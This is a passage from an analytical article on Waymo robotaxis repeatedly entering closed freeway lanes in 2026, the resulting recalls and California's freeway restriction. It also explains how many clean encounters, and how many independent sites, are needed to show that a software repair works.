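Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

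Neither version of the report gives any test results, such as how many closures the new software had passed by 25 June, at how many sites, or how often it had failed.

### Failing to recognise a closure and ranking it too low

The two causes need different repairs, and repairing only one can leave the car behaving exactly as before. For example, a much simplified planner might give every option a penalty and pick the option with the lowest. Waiting behind a stopped lorry has a penalty of 50. The penalty for entering the closed lane beside it is a fixed weight multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed.

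| Weight for a closed lane | Confidence that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 8 | Enters |
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | Enters |
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 | Enters |
| 200 | 0.9 | 180 | Waits |

In the first row, recognition is poor and the weight is too low. Improving only the recognition gives the second row, and raising only the weight gives the third. The car still enters the lane in both cases, so a team that tried one repair at a time might wrongly discard both.

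To tell the causes apart, engineers can replay a recorded entry and mark the closure by hand in the data sent to the planner. If the planner waits, recognition was the only fault in that case. If it still enters, the priority is wrong, whether or not the system recognized the closure.

The higher weight can also make the car stop needlessly. A stray cone on an open lane might give a confidence of 0.3 and a penalty of 60, and the car would then sit behind the lorry, which is dangerous on a freeway. Verification therefore has to include open lanes with odd objects in them and count needless stops as failures.

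The June remedy was designed to address both causes and, if both repairs failed, to slow a car already inside a zone. Yet cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. A missed installation is unlikely to explain this, since the whole fleet had the update by the end of June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the new defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits the phrase to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but his link leads to Waymo's new recall report, number 26E086. The phrase is broad enough to include both of the old causes. At least one of the two June repairs was insufficient, and Waymo's logs would be needed to show which.

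### October and November

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the new entries from the recall documents, and the table combines them with the entries from the spring.

| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered | What Waymo had already changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Nothing |
| 19 April | 5 | Nothing |
| 18 May | 7 | Response to closures, after the Phoenix entries |
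| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software and operations, in June |
| 9 November | 3 | A further update on 6 November |

Press reports give different dates for the events in the last row. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), citing a DMV spokesperson, dates the three entries, on Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the same date. The date of 9 November is more likely to be right because it comes from the company's own report to the regulator and agrees with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on Tuesday 17 November placed the entries in the previous week.

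The difference between 5 and 9 November matters for judging the repair, because Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words Wilkins quotes. Had the cars entered on the 5th, the entries would have predated the update and been no test of it. They entered on the 9th, so cars were still reaching coned-off lanes and driving into them three days after the update. The wording also suggests that the update mainly reduced how often cars met a closure, which does little for a car that meets one anyway.

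The vehicle counts differ as well. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently the entire driverless fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. Someone probably copied that number from the June recall, which gave the same figure but covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving.

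A day after the Burlingame entries, by Rivers' account, a Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back all lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to overtake on the shoulder until the police blocked it. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break has no cones or signs, so the improvement, as Waymo described it, would not have applied.

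The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving in California from 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, so this time the restriction applied wherever the software drove on freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the other areas that had freeway rides as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

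On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its cars stay off freeways in the meantime. The second concerns manual traffic control, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this recall on 6 November.

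Rivers describes this defect as a failure to stay stopped. If that is right, the software has to keep obeying an instruction when the person who gave it is out of sight. A test that always keeps the officer in view would never find the fault, so the team has to hide the officer behind a bus for two seconds, then ten, then thirty, and see when the car sets off.

### How many clean encounters are enough

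A repaired system must at least handle the recorded failures correctly. Paired tests before release can also show whether the change helped and whether it harmed anything else. Neither test measures the failure rate on real roads. To measure that, the operator has to count how often vehicles encounter the condition that caused the failure.

Let p be the chance that the car fails at one closure. If encounters are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

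(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule used for checking labels, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. After 100 such encounters, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the operator needs about 4,700 encounters to make the same claim. The operator can discard the failure and restart the count only if it has changed the software, and it must then discard all the earlier encounters too. Even a good system, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 encounters.

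Showing that a repair improved the software takes much less evidence than showing that the failure rate is now below 1 in 1,000. If the old software failed at one closure in 200, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 600 closures without a failure. A company announcing a repair should say which of the two claims its evidence supports.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many closures the fleet passes. Waymo's eight autumn entries came over 37 days, and California judged the cars an imminent hazard. If the cars met about 216 closures a night, or about 8,000 in all, their failure rate was 1 in 1,000. At that traffic, keeping to one entry a year would require a rate of about 1 in 79,000. Showing such a rate would take about 237,000 encounters without an entry, which would take three years.

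No company will wait three years for that, so it has to reduce the risk in other ways. One way is to keep cars away from planned closures. If road authorities' bulletins let the fleet avoid 90% of these, entries into them fall by 90%, even if the failure rate at each closure stays the same. Emergency closures and traffic breaks aren't in the bulletins, so for those the company has to rely on simulation, staged closures on a test track, and driving slowly if a car does enter one.

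### Why similar sites count for less

The 3/n rule requires independent encounters. If 100 Waymos pass the same row of cones on the same night, they run the same software in nearly the same scene. If the first one gets through, the others probably will too, so the company learns little more from 100 passes than from one.

Failures cluster for the same reason. Sixteen of the 24 entries have an exact date, and all 16 fell on four days. A company that treated these 16 failures as independent would misjudge the problem, and it will misjudge the repair if it treats clean passes that way.

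Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With m encounters at each site and a correlation ρ between outcomes at the same site, n encounters are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At ρ = 0 every pass is a fresh trial, and at ρ = 1 all passes at a site end the same way. The table applies the correction to 3,000 clean encounters.

| Number of sites | Passes at each | Upper limit if ρ = 0.1 | Upper limit if ρ = 0.5 |
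|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 0.19% | 0.55% |
| 30 | 100 | 1.1% | 5.0% |

With 30 sites, the same 3,000 clean encounters may therefore support a claim 50 times weaker. The operator cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because it contains no failures to correlate. It can estimate ρ from the earlier failures or from simulated ones or, more cautiously, count each site once.

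Waymo returned to freeways in June, nine days after the first installation. In that time, a hundred test cars that each passed three closures a night would have had 2,700 encounters. But if the region had 20 closures a night and many stayed in place all week, the cars might have seen only about 100 different ones. Counting each closure once gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Waymo may have had much better evidence from simulation, but the public filing contains none.

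The sites must also cover the kinds of closure the cars will meet. Thousands of trouble-free drives past ramp signs in Phoenix would not have revealed the problem with cones in California. When checking a fix for how the cars handle closed lanes, the operator should keep separate counts for ramp signs, cones beside the car's own lane, night work and police roadblocks.

Factories run into the same limit sooner. A plant that starts up four times a year would need 750 years to collect 3,000 start-ups. A kiln may burn hundreds of loads of limestone in a month, but if all the loads come from one quarry face, they count as little more than one test of the new fuel setting. After repairing a learned controller, a plant therefore has to rely more on its interlocks, which technicians can test as often as they like by tripping them on purpose.

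### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter, but 24 entries into closures, 11 of them after a recall repair, are hard to call isolated. They may well be rare among all the closures the cars pass. Waymo also pointed out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. According to Wilkins, it called the November recalls "standard steps" in validating its technology.

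The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers, over miles driven with no human at the wheel. In June it had claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 170 million miles. That is a reduction of about 92%, which is broadly consistent with the 95% figure.

If these figures are right, banning Waymo altogether would probably cause more injuries than it prevented, because many of its passengers would travel in cars with human drivers instead. A freeway ban would probably cause some injuries for the same reason, and the DMV should take them into account.

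They cannot show that the cars now handle closed lanes. The autumn entries caused no collisions, so they count as zero in a crash statistic, however close a car came to a worker. Driving near closures is also a tiny part of the total. For example, suppose it makes up one mile in 10,000, and that Waymo's serious-crash rate there is ten times the human average while its rate elsewhere is 5% of that average. The overall rate is then

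0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.051

of the human rate. The company could still report a reduction of 94.9%, with a severe problem in the places where people work on foot beside the traffic.

The useful comparison would be how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter a closure, per closure passed, on the same roads. Human drivers also enter coned-off lanes, mostly when drunk, distracted or confused. If Waymo's rate were lower, it would have a strong case for returning to freeways. Waymo can calculate its own rate from its logs.

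### Lifting the restriction and watching for recurrence

California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that it has set no timeline. "Reliably" has no number attached, so the decision would be easier to judge and harder to rush if the DMV stated what failure rate it will accept, which kinds of closure the evidence must cover, and how many sites it must include.

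Waymo can still gather evidence of a fix on the road. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist will take over before the car reaches a closure's cones, so each takeover near a closure should count as a failure unless a replay shows that the car would have stayed out.

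An operator lifting a restriction could start with one city, in daylight, on freeways with no listed closures, and add nights and known construction later. It should decide in advance how many entries would bring the restriction back. If the claimed rate of 1 entry per 1,000 encounters is correct and there are 200 encounters in the first week, the chance of at least one entry is 18%, and of two or more just under 2%. The operator might therefore investigate after one entry and restore the restriction immediately after two at different sites.

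Waymo would have stopped sooner under such a rule. One of its cars drove into a construction zone on 11 April, but its Field Safety Committee did not begin reviewing the case until 20 April, by which time five more cars had done the same. In the autumn, cars were still using freeways after eight such entries.

Waymo's school bus recall shows that monitoring must continue for months after a fix. Its cars had stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then set off again too early, and the company reported a software remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December 2025. Eleven months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that remedy had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations that prompted the inquiry happened after Waymo said the cars had the new software. Recordings of old failures should stay in the test set for every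 later release, because an update for one problem can undo the repair of another.
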